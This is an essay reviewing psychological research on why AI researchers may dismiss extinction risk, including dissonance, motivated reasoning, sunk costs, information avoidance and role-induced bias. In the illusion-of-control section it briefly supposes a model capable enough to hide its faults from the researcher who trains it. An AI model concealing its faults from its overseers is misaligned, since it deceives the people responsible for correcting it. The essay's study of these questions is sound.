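David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about extinction himself, gave a less accusing explanation in *Facing ai extinction* (2023), writing that the main reasons for his colleagues' lack of concern were "cultural and historical". Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were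 too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

Early predictions about AI did fail. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016) includes this forecast in a study of the field's optimism and pessimism. A critic of Bostrom, in an essay republished by Transcend Media Service, says researchers later became cautious because "decades of bitter experience" had taught them how hard it is to create intelligence. On this view, they had learned from their mistakes and were hardly in denial.

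Krueger's explanation makes sense of the claim that puzzles Russell, that superhuman machines are impossible. A field that has been mocked for promising too much may consider it modest and responsible to say so. The explanation also fits Selman's slides, in which researchers took the subject more seriously once their machines began to work. If they had mainly been afraid of the danger, they might have resisted the idea more as it came closer. Some did, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that by 2023 many of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about extinction risk.

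But broken promises can't explain the silence that Wiener and Good noticed in the 1960s, when the promises were still new. Simon's generation was confident of success and still said little about its dangers. Wiener suggested another reason. Science develops so slowly that a scientist sees only a small part of the process in a lifetime. He called the effort to imagine where it leads "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable", but thought scientists had a duty to make it.

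Embarrassment is also a better explanation for why people drop a subject than for the arguments they make when someone else raises it. A computer scientist who dismisses the risk because calculators never took over the world is using an argument she would probably reject in a student's essay. She seems to be applying a lower standard of proof to a welcome conclusion, which is one sign of avoidance. However, Russell chose the worst of dozens of examples he had read or heard at conferences, and people who have never thought about a question often answer it badly. To detect a double standard, one would need to know how the same researchers treated equally weak arguments for alarm.

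The two explanations can also both be true. If colleagues regard a subject as science fiction, a researcher who would rather not think about it has an acceptable excuse, and she may never learn whether she would have avoided it anyway. But Krueger's account doesn't depend on researchers wanting to avoid the subject. He says that he knew the arguments about AI seeking power before 2012 and assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. Many of those researchers may have assumed the same about one another.

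## How do identity and invested effort shape what researchers believe?

Bengio's explanation, unlike Krueger's account of his colleagues' silence, depends on researchers wanting to look away. Bengio writes that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing something useful, and that this gives them the energy to work. Accepting the argument that AI is dangerous would mean questioning their role, their work and, in his words, "our own sense of value".

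This is a case of cognitive dissonance. Lena, the fictional researcher who received the worrying paper, could reduce hers in several ways, some much harder than others. She could change her work, but she might lose a salary, a team and the benefit of years of specialised practice. She could come to accept herself as someone who does dangerous things because they are interesting. Or she could change what she believes about the evidence, for instance by deciding that the tests in the paper were too artificial to matter. She gives up almost nothing this way, because she keeps her job and her self-respect, and if she is wrong, other people will bear most of the consequences, probably years later.

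People also adjust their beliefs to justify their behavior in much smaller matters. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching resource, gives the example of Paul, who eats meat against his own values and may convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals.

Bardon divides the process into two stages. First, a wish influences what a person comes to believe, without her noticing. Then she consciously thinks up reasons to defend the belief. A colleague who argues with Lena would hear only those later reasons, so refuting one might lead her to produce another.

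### Lying for a dollar

Leon Festinger, the American psychologist who proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, thought dissonance depended on a ratio, D/(D + C). D stands for everything a person knows that conflicts with what she has done, and C for everything that supports it, such as a reward or a threat. If D is 4 and C is 1, the ratio is 0.8. A bigger reward that raises C to 12 lowers it to 0.25. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that people paid a lot to say something untrue will go on disbelieving it, while people paid a little will start to believe it.

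*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) tested this on 71 male Stanford students. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what each student had received asked them what they thought of the experiment, apparently for a separate study.

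| Group (20 students each) | Enjoyment of the tasks, −5 to +5 | Wish to take part in a similar experiment, −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who lied for a dollar seemed to have persuaded themselves that their lie was true. Raters who studied recordings of their conversations with the woman found them no more enthusiastic than the $20 group, so they hadn't simply argued harder. The differences in enjoyment were larger than chance would usually produce, though the evidence on the other question was weaker.

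If the theory is right, the highest-paid AI researchers are not necessarily the most likely to deceive themselves in this way. An engineer with an enormous salary can tell herself that she does the work for the money, but a professor who does the same research because he loves it can't justify it that way.

### The test in 39 laboratories

Each group had only twenty students, and later researchers usually changed the procedure. They asked people to write an essay against their own views and varied how free the writers felt to refuse. The theory predicts that writers who felt freer to refuse will change their minds more, because they have less of an excuse for what they wrote.

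Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tried this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modeled their study on a 1983 experiment with only 30 participants, which had reported an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other university policies.

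Students who heard the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the unpopular policy, they averaged 2.60, compared with 2.66 for students who had simply received instructions. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14. Arguing for the policy therefore made students slightly less hostile to it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, regardless of how free they felt.

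Dissonance could still explain that shift. Both groups who argued against their own views felt more conflicted than the third group. However, among students who felt free to refuse, those who reported more conflict were less favourable to the policy afterwards. If they had changed their opinions to relieve the discomfort, one might expect the reverse. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this finding because they didn't design the study to test the role of emotion. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the students spent a few minutes thinking of good arguments and found them somewhat persuasive.

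Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who defend the theory, objected that even the students without the reminder felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that people in the equivalent group had felt even freer in nine earlier experiments, and the researchers who ran them had still counted the results as support. Sleegers and colleagues agree that testing one procedure doesn't disprove the theory. They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per condition. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology reliably would take about 86.

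*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* quotes a defence of the theory that cites "literally thousands of pieces of evidence" its critics leave out. Sleegers and colleagues doubt that many small experiments amount to strong evidence, because unsuccessful ones may never have been published. Another problem is that Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 of their 71 students, including three who refused the money and two who told the woman the truth. People with firm opinions are more likely to defy instructions and less likely to change their minds, so excluding them can make an effect appear where there is none.

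The remaining effect is modest, but it may matter for AI researchers. A scientist who writes in every grant application that her work will cure diseases may come to believe it more firmly, even if she has never felt uncomfortable about the risks. The students in the 39 laboratories wrote for five minutes at most, and nobody has measured the effect of writing grant applications for thirty years.

### Effort and failed prophecies

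Lena has also worked hard to get where she is, and people may overvalue what they have suffered for. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) recruited 63 women students for a discussion group about sex. Before joining, a third had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a third read milder words, and the rest faced no test. They all then listened to a recorded discussion, made as dull as possible, about the sexual behaviour of lower animals. Women who had the harsh initiation gave the discussion and the speakers a total score of about 195, compared with 171 after the mild initiation and 170 after none.

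According to the usual interpretation, as The Atlantic explains it, a woman who considers herself smart wonders how she ended up in such a stupid group, so she concentrates on whatever is good about it. The women who got in easily have little to justify and can see that the group is boring.

This effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. According to *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on research from other fields, American student fraternities with harsher initiations don't have greater solidarity, and compulsory military service doesn't lead conscripts to justify it. Fraternities differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't rule out the effect. But if the effect were large, fraternities would be one of the first places one would expect to see it.

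The most famous story about commitment comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin expected a flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, they wrote, her followers believed more strongly than ever and began looking for converts. That night Charles Laughead, one of the most committed followers and a doctor who had lost his job over his beliefs, told Riecken that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt".

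Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. Afterwards, Martin took back her prophecy and the group dissolved. Laughead made his speech because Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", had said he was losing his own faith and asked Laughead for help. Martin wrote her message explaining why the flood hadn't happened only after Riecken came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone. But in AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'*, Poulomi Saha, who is writing a book about the public's fascination with cults, accuses Kelly of cherry-picking from limited material.

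If Kelly is right, people who had given up a great deal for a belief abandoned it when it failed. Defenders of dissonance theory can accept this, since they also say that people respond to reality and that a failed prediction strengthens belief only under certain conditions. But Martin's followers had a set date on which they would learn whether the prediction was true. An AI researcher who believes her work is safe has no such date, and could go on believing it for her whole career.

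Defenders and critics of cognitive dissonance theory have used it against each other. Harmon-Jones wrote that a New Yorker journalist who questioned the theory had avoided inconvenient evidence, as the theory predicts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argued that Festinger and his colleagues fit the theory better than the cult did, because their own prediction failed and they then campaigned for it. Both may be right, but Sleegers and colleagues worry that the theory is so flexible that nothing could refute it. If people don't change their beliefs, a defender can say that they trivialised the conflict instead, or blamed their discomfort on something else. Someone who applies the theory to AI researchers can always find a similar explanation.

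### Building a case

Ziva Kunda's account of motivated reasoning depends less on discomfort. It holds that people need a reasonable-looking case for the conclusion they want. In an experiment she published in 1987, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine put women at risk of disease. Among men, who were not at risk, there was no such difference between those who consumed a lot of caffeine and those who didn't.

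She also stressed the limits on what people can bring themselves to believe. In work with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong, she led students to think that extraverts do better in life. Introverts then described themselves as somewhat more outgoing, but still as introverts. The dissonance experiments fit this pattern. Students who had lied for a dollar rated the peg-and-spool tasks 1.35 out of a possible 5, and students who had argued for higher fees still firmly opposed them.

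Wishes should therefore influence beliefs most when the evidence is inconclusive. An engineer would struggle to believe a bridge was safe after it had collapsed, but when Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, no measurement could have shown him to be wrong. He could also argue for a distant date better than most people, because he had published papers on what AI systems still lacked. This doesn't mean he was rationalising, since a researcher with good reasons for a belief may write the same paper as one who is making excuses.

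It is uncertain whether skill makes the problem worse, since experts may be better at defending their mistakes but are also better at noticing them. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of made-up results to interpret. When the table described a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually did better. When the same kind of table described a ban on carrying handguns, they did better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, so the most skilled people disagreed the most. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce this effect of skill.

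### Wasted years and useful skills

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine that they ran an aircraft company and had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival then started selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last million to finish the plane. Only 10 of 60 others said they would spend a million on the same plane when no money had been spent on it yet.

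They also ran an experiment with real money, giving randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre in Ohio an unexpected discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 saw about 4.1 of the five plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. The difference disappeared in the second half.

Most experiments on sunk costs measure what people do, but Arkes and Blumer also asked about beliefs. People who had already invested in a project rated it more likely to succeed than people who had not. This is closer to what Bengio describes, because investing changed what people believed.

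The sunk cost effect has replicated better than the effect of choice on dissonance, at least in imaginary situations. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked over 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine they had a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined they had paid for it said they were more likely to go, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Evidence from real purchases is less consistent. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water purifier door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, and gave some buyers a surprise discount. Paying more did not make families use it more.

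A researcher who stays in her field after twenty years isn't necessarily making this mistake, because she still has the skills she built in that time. If Lena is excellent at training language models and would be a mediocre biologist, she has a good reason to keep training language models. She could check her motives by imagining that she had the same skills but had spent no time acquiring them. If she would still choose her current project, the six years aren't what keeps her there.

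However, her skills are a reason to do the work, not evidence that it is safe. It would also be a mistake for her to conclude that the work probably isn't dangerous because she would lose a lot if it were. AI researchers have more choice than this example suggests. Work on making AI systems safe uses many of the same skills as work on making them more capable, so leaving a project needn't end a researcher's career.

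### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared what happened in each scientist's specialties with what happened in similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

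After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published about a fifth less in the scientist's specialties. People who had never worked with the scientist published a little under a tenth more in them. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to enter while the leader was alive.

The economists counted publications and did not measure what anyone believed, so their results don't show that the eminent scientists had been clinging to their old ideas. A leader can be open to criticism and still discourage newcomers, who may expect to lose an argument with her or think that she has already done the interesting work. Few of the scientists who died had been in a position to block rivals directly, for example as journal editors or members of grant committees, though their collaborators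 sometimes were.

Evidence about beliefs gives Planck less support. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, studied how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Older scientists were slower, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. So the effects of eminent scientists' deaths are better evidence of how a field works than of how its leaders think. If the best-known people in AI had treated safety as a waste of time, younger researchers might have avoided it whether or not those people were deceiving themselves.

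### Three men with the same prize

Invested effort does not by itself decide what researchers believe about the dangers of AI. Bengio had worked on neural networks for more than 35 years when he changed his mind about the danger in 2023, and Hinton, who also came to accept it, had worked on them for even longer. Few people had invested more of their lives in the technology.

Perhaps the evidence had become too strong for them to build the kind of case Kunda describes, since ChatGPT made it much harder to argue that capable AI was a century away. This would also fit the better experiments, where the effects are small enough for good evidence to overcome.

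Their success may have helped too. A Turing Award winner doesn't need his next paper to prove that his life was worthwhile, but a doctoral student might. Vaidis and colleagues mention a 1983 finding that people change their attitudes less in dissonance experiments if they first affirm something they value about themselves. That study was small, like most of its kind, but it is plausible that people who are secure in other ways find it easier to admit they were wrong.

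Identity could also have pushed Bengio to warn about AI. He wanted to be someone whose work is good for humanity, and once he believed AI was dangerous, he could stay that person by working on safety. But if the same self-image can lead a scientist either to dismiss a danger or to devote himself to reducing it, we can't predict from it which he will do.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and all three had spent decades on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI's risks and LeCun isn't, so something other than invested effort or honours must explain the difference. They may weigh the technical evidence differently.

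### Considering the opposite

Bengio asks researchers on both sides to be humble and curious, and to avoid committing publicly to one view. He compares overconfident scientists to machine-learning models that fit the same data equally well but disagree wildly where there is none. His advice is sensible, but an experiment from 1984 suggests that intending to follow it may not be enough.

In *Considering the Opposite*, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who were for or against the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. In an earlier experiment like this, students had found the study that agreed with them more convincing and said that they now held their original view more strongly. This time, the researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but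 this made no noticeable difference. They told others to ask themselves at every step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students rated the two studies more evenly and didn't become more extreme in their views.

The students who tried to be fair probably thought they already were. The other instruction gave them a way to check for a double standard. When Lena's model passes a safety test, she could ask whether she would have trusted the test if the model had failed. Doing the same with a bad result would keep her from accepting weak evidence of danger just because she is anxious to be responsible.

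The remedy takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to find out whether Lena's motives are pure. But the students had no careers at stake, and the experimenters told them exactly when to use it. A researcher who would rather not know the answer has to decide on her own to ask the question.

She should also keep the exercise short. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people who knew how an event had turned out to think of ways it could have gone differently. Those asked for ten found this so difficult that they became more convinced the outcome had been inevitable.

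## Why do people avoid thinking about a danger?

People also avoid thinking about dangers that don't threaten their careers or their self-image. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. In a conversation published online, he told Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients include people working on AI safety, that many people thank him for explaining the danger of AI and then change the subject, because "it sounds really bad to think about this too much". He wasn't talking about AI researchers in particular, so most of these people presumably had no career in AI to protect.

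Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for seven years without feeling afraid. After GPT-4 came out, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. He says he still sometimes has to hide from the subject to function. Both men admit they notice coping mechanisms more easily in people who disagree with them.

### Preferring not to know

Golman and colleagues argue that information can hurt people, because they have to live with their beliefs as well as act on them. A frightening belief makes them unhappy whether or not it is useful. Standard economic theory, by contrast, assumes that information can't hurt, because people can ignore whatever is useless. People may also avoid information for strategic reasons. A union leader who never asks her members how low a wage they would accept can bargain harder, because she can't reveal the figure.

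In one experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, people could learn whether they carried either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Those who paid were avoiding the result deliberately, not because they were too busy to find out. But most people did not pay, even for the second virus.

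Learning something bad usually feels worse than suspecting it, at least at first, because news captures a person's attention. Partial information can be especially unpleasant. A patient may learn from a positive test that she has a disease but not how it will progress, so she worries about questions nobody can answer. The paper Lena received similarly describes a danger without saying when it might arrive, how likely it is or what would prevent it.

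Golman and colleagues say it isn't inherently irrational to avoid information that would make you miserable. For example, a nervous student may do worse in an exam after failing a practice test. But people often misjudge how they will feel. One study followed patients whose bowel surgery left them with an artificial opening. Those with a permanent opening gradually became as happy as the general population, while those who might have it reversed became less happy. Although the patients weren't avoiding information, their experience suggests that uncertainty can be harder to live with than bad news. Avoidance can also harm other people, for example when someone skips an HIV test and infects a partner.

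### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, death follows about 20 years later, and there is no cure. The child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test can show for certain whether she has.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined. About 7% took it over the next ten years. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might double the cost.

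Among the people who remained untested, those with few symptoms estimated their chance of having the gene fairly accurately, at about 40% on average. Those whose symptoms made the disease virtually certain were too hopeful. They put their chance at only 52% on average, and 11% said there was no chance that they had it.

They also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, and they made more changes to their finances. People who didn't know whether they had the gene behaved almost exactly like those who knew they didn't have it, rather than falling somewhere in between. Even a risk above 90% made little difference, though people at that level may have retired somewhat more often.

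Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which an untested person can believe what she likes but has to act on it. Suppose that she has the gene with probability *p*. Believing she is healthy makes the years before she finds out more pleasant, and δ is the weight she gives to this. If she does have the gene, living as though she didn't will eventually cost her Ω. For someone who would otherwise live as if healthy, the test is worth

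*p*(Ω − δ) − *C*,

where *C* is what the test costs her. If Ω is 0.6 and δ is 0.4, the test is worth 0.10 before its cost at a risk of 50%, and 0.15 at a risk of 75%. This fits the finding that people with more symptoms were more likely to take it. If δ is 0.7, the test is worth less than nothing, and she would refuse it even if it were free.

Refusing the test isn't a mistake in this model, because the person who enjoys the hope also bears its consequences. But if Lena wrongly believes that her models are safe, everyone bears the consequences, and she is one of so many researchers that her own choices hardly affect whether she comes to harm. Her personal Ω is therefore tiny, and even a little comfort could outweigh it. It could be rational for each researcher to avoid the subject even if all of them would be better off facing it.

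The study has some weaknesses as evidence of avoidance. The examiners didn't tell people what signs they had seen, so some of the optimists may not have noticed their symptoms, though Oster and colleagues tried to allow for this. Many people who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private, so others may have avoided it because they worried about insurance. A later response, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, is named for another possibility, that the disease itself makes people less aware of their condition. Oster and colleagues had considered whether confusion could explain the optimism, but they found the same pattern in people with mild symptoms.

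### Investors who don't look

*The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) argued that investors look at their savings less when they expect bad news. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that investors logged into their accounts 9.5% less after the market fell. Columbia Business School reports that the study covered 1.1 million investors and that men, older people and wealthier people were more likely to behave this way.

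Some of these logins can't have been for information. Golman and colleagues point out that if the market had risen, investors often logged in more than once on the same weekend, even though the market was closed and their balances couldn't have changed. These investors seem to have enjoyed looking at their balances, so part of the 9.5% may reflect the pleasure of seeing gains rather than a fear of seeing losses.

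*The Ostrich in Us*, a study of financial records, found that people looked at their bank accounts less when they were short of cash or in debt, which is when they would seem to have the most reason to check.

Looking away may even have helped the investors. Those who did it were less likely to trade after a fall, which may have kept them from panic selling. The effect is also modest, since logins dropped by only 9.5%.

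### Liking a technology

A researcher can underrate a danger without being afraid of it. According to the theory of the affect heuristic, people judge a technology's risks and benefits partly by how they feel about it. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. But a technology such as AI could have both large benefits and large risks.

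Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating. If feelings are a mental shortcut, people should rely on them more when hurried. Hurried students who rated an item as more beneficial than their peers did also tended to rate it as less risky (average correlation −0.37). The link was weaker among students who could take their time (−0.12). However, the groups were small, and the difference between them was less clear when Finucane and colleagues compared each student's own ratings across the items. The link may also be weaker among AI researchers, who have years to think about risk.

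In a second experiment, people read a text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales before and after reading. The texts changed their opinions of things they hadn't read about:

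| What the text told them | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

Three of the four results support the theory. The last does not, because the theory predicts that perceived risk would rise, and it didn't. The third result matters most for Lena, who probably hears every week about what AI could do for medicine. Hearing this may make her feel safer, even though it is no evidence about whether people can control AI.

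Efendic and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't prove that feelings cause the effect. People may instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Whatever the cause, this is not avoidance, because people can make the mistake without finding the conclusion unwelcome.

### Critch's list

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, listed several biases that could mislead AI developers in a 2018 draft of a research agenda. A prospective co-author asked for the list to come out, fearing that academic AI researchers wouldn't know enough cognitive science. Critch, in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, later published it anyway ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He says he chose biases that had replicated well:

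- Illusion of control: people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify.
- Scope insensitivity: people's intuitions about a harm hardly change when it becomes ten or a hundred times larger.
- Escalation of commitment: another name for the sunk cost effect.
- Mere exposure: people come to like things that they see often.
- Optimism bias: people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others like them.

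The illusion of control is especially relevant to a technology that people might lose control of. Lena spends her days correcting her model. When it gives a dangerous answer, she adjusts the training and the answer improves. After a few hundred successes, she may feel that she could correct any model, including one capable enough to hide its faults from her. Her confidence is partly justified, because her experience is evidence about the models she has worked on. She could test it by writing down, before each attempt, how likely she thinks it is to work. If she says 90% and succeeds 60% of the time, she has less control than she feels she has. But this test wouldn't tell her much about a model far more capable than any she has tried it on.

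Optimism bias could lead every lab to think that its own system is safer than its competitors'. If five labs each believe that theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong. But most labs could be right to believe that they are safer than average, just as nine in ten drivers are safer than average if the tenth causes nearly all the accidents. Critch adds that developers may accept that their system could harm some people but not imagine that it could kill the developers themselves.

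Critch noted that people can also overestimate a technology's risks and so lose its benefits. He didn't think this was holding AI back, perhaps because its researchers were well funded and generally optimistic.

### When fear draws attention

Ivanov compares AI risk to death, which everyone knows is coming and most people prefer not to think about. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, reminders of death make people defend their culture and values more strongly, because these give them a sense of lasting significance. If so, a warning about human extinction might make a researcher more protective of her field.

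In a well-known 1994 experiment on terror management theory, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to repeat this in laboratories across the country and found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that some of the laboratories had tested too few people. Even so, the experiment is a weak basis for explaining what anyone thinks about AI.

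Fear often makes a danger seem greater. Efendic and colleagues cite a study in which photographs of flooded houses raised people's estimates of risk. Psychologists have argued that fearful people are more pessimistic about risks than angry people. A replication with 780 Americans, *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), supported this for risk judgements overall but not for negative events considered separately.

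Ivanov responded to his own fear by finding out more about the danger. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models was conscious. Ivanov read the model's conversation with the engineer, had panic attacks, and asked every technical expert he knew about the danger. He thinks he cares about such things partly because he is an anxious person. Yet he says he has no mental picture of how an AI catastrophe would happen, and there are no photographs of one. People may avoid thinking about the danger because it is frightening, and it may also be too hard to picture to hold their attention.

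People are not consistently more likely to avoid thinking about a danger as it grows. Golman and colleagues cite research in which women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor, whereas people at risk of Huntington's disease were more likely to get tested once they had symptoms.

The prospect of treatment has a clearer effect. In another study that Golman and colleagues describe, between 33% and 47% of people said they would take a test for a genetic condition if it was untreatable, and between 80% and 93% said they would if a treatment was available. Meindertsma has noticed something similar, and thinks people find it easier to accept that AI is dangerous if they can see something to do about it. Patients, investors and students may be a poor guide to AI researchers, who can often do more about the danger than a patient can do about her genes. But if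 researchers resemble the patients, more of them would keep reading a warning that gave them a problem to work on than a more frightening one.

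## How do jobs, money and reputation affect judgements of risk?

An AI researcher may have a salary, shares in her company and a reputation in her field, all of which are worth more if her work is safe. These interests could lead her to sincerely believe that the danger is small. She could also still worry about the danger but keep quiet at work to protect them.

One way to test whether people believe what they say about a risk is to ask for their judgement in private and pay them if it is accurate. This gives anyone who was only pretending a reason to say what they really think.

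### Taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues staged a mock lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). One person played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000, and another played the driver. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas and guessed what a judge had awarded, earning a dollar if they came within $5,000. Then they tried to settle. Some people learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading settled less often, which we wouldn't expect if people exaggerate just to bargain harder.

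Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 98 business students and rewarded accurate guesses of the judge's award with money or course marks. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $22,000 more on average than those playing the driver, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Over a third of the pairs failed to settle. Among other students, who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was under $5,000 and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

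The effect of timing may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much weaker effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but they still considered the replication a success.

In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students in mock hearings of an insider-trading case. Over half of those who had to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had to argue against it. Most had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Spamann reminded some of them to answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect.

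Larger payments for accuracy may not reduce bias much either. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites an experiment that offered students 100 euros for correctly predicting a court's ruling. The students still favoured the side they had worked for.

### Auditors and agents

An auditor has a duty to judge a company's accounts impartially, but the company is also the client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. They asked some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had good reason to be on guard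 against bias, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In another experiment, 112 people played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After giving public advice, each agent privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters, and could earn $3 for coming close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. When Moore and colleagues asked the agents how much their role had influenced their estimates, the two groups together acknowledged only about $1 million of this $7.8 million difference.

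In a study by Moore and colleagues, some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped that their client would reward them afterwards. In their public advice, the agents hoping for a reward endorsed the client's own valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the others, and most of their changes made it more extreme. But the researchers found no clear effect of pay on the agents' private valuations. Agents with a fixed fee also leaned towards their side, though they gained nothing by it.

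If the same is true at a frontier lab, belonging to a team might affect Lena's beliefs more than her shares do. But the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny, and nobody knows how a few million dollars would have affected the agents' private opinions.

These people may not have been avoiding anything. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because the bias continues after people have given up the role and no longer have a motive. A person who has spent an hour looking for arguments on one side may just remember those arguments better. Lena could become biased in this way after a week of writing the case for releasing her model, even if she were willing to hear that it was dangerous. Having someone else write the case against release would help.

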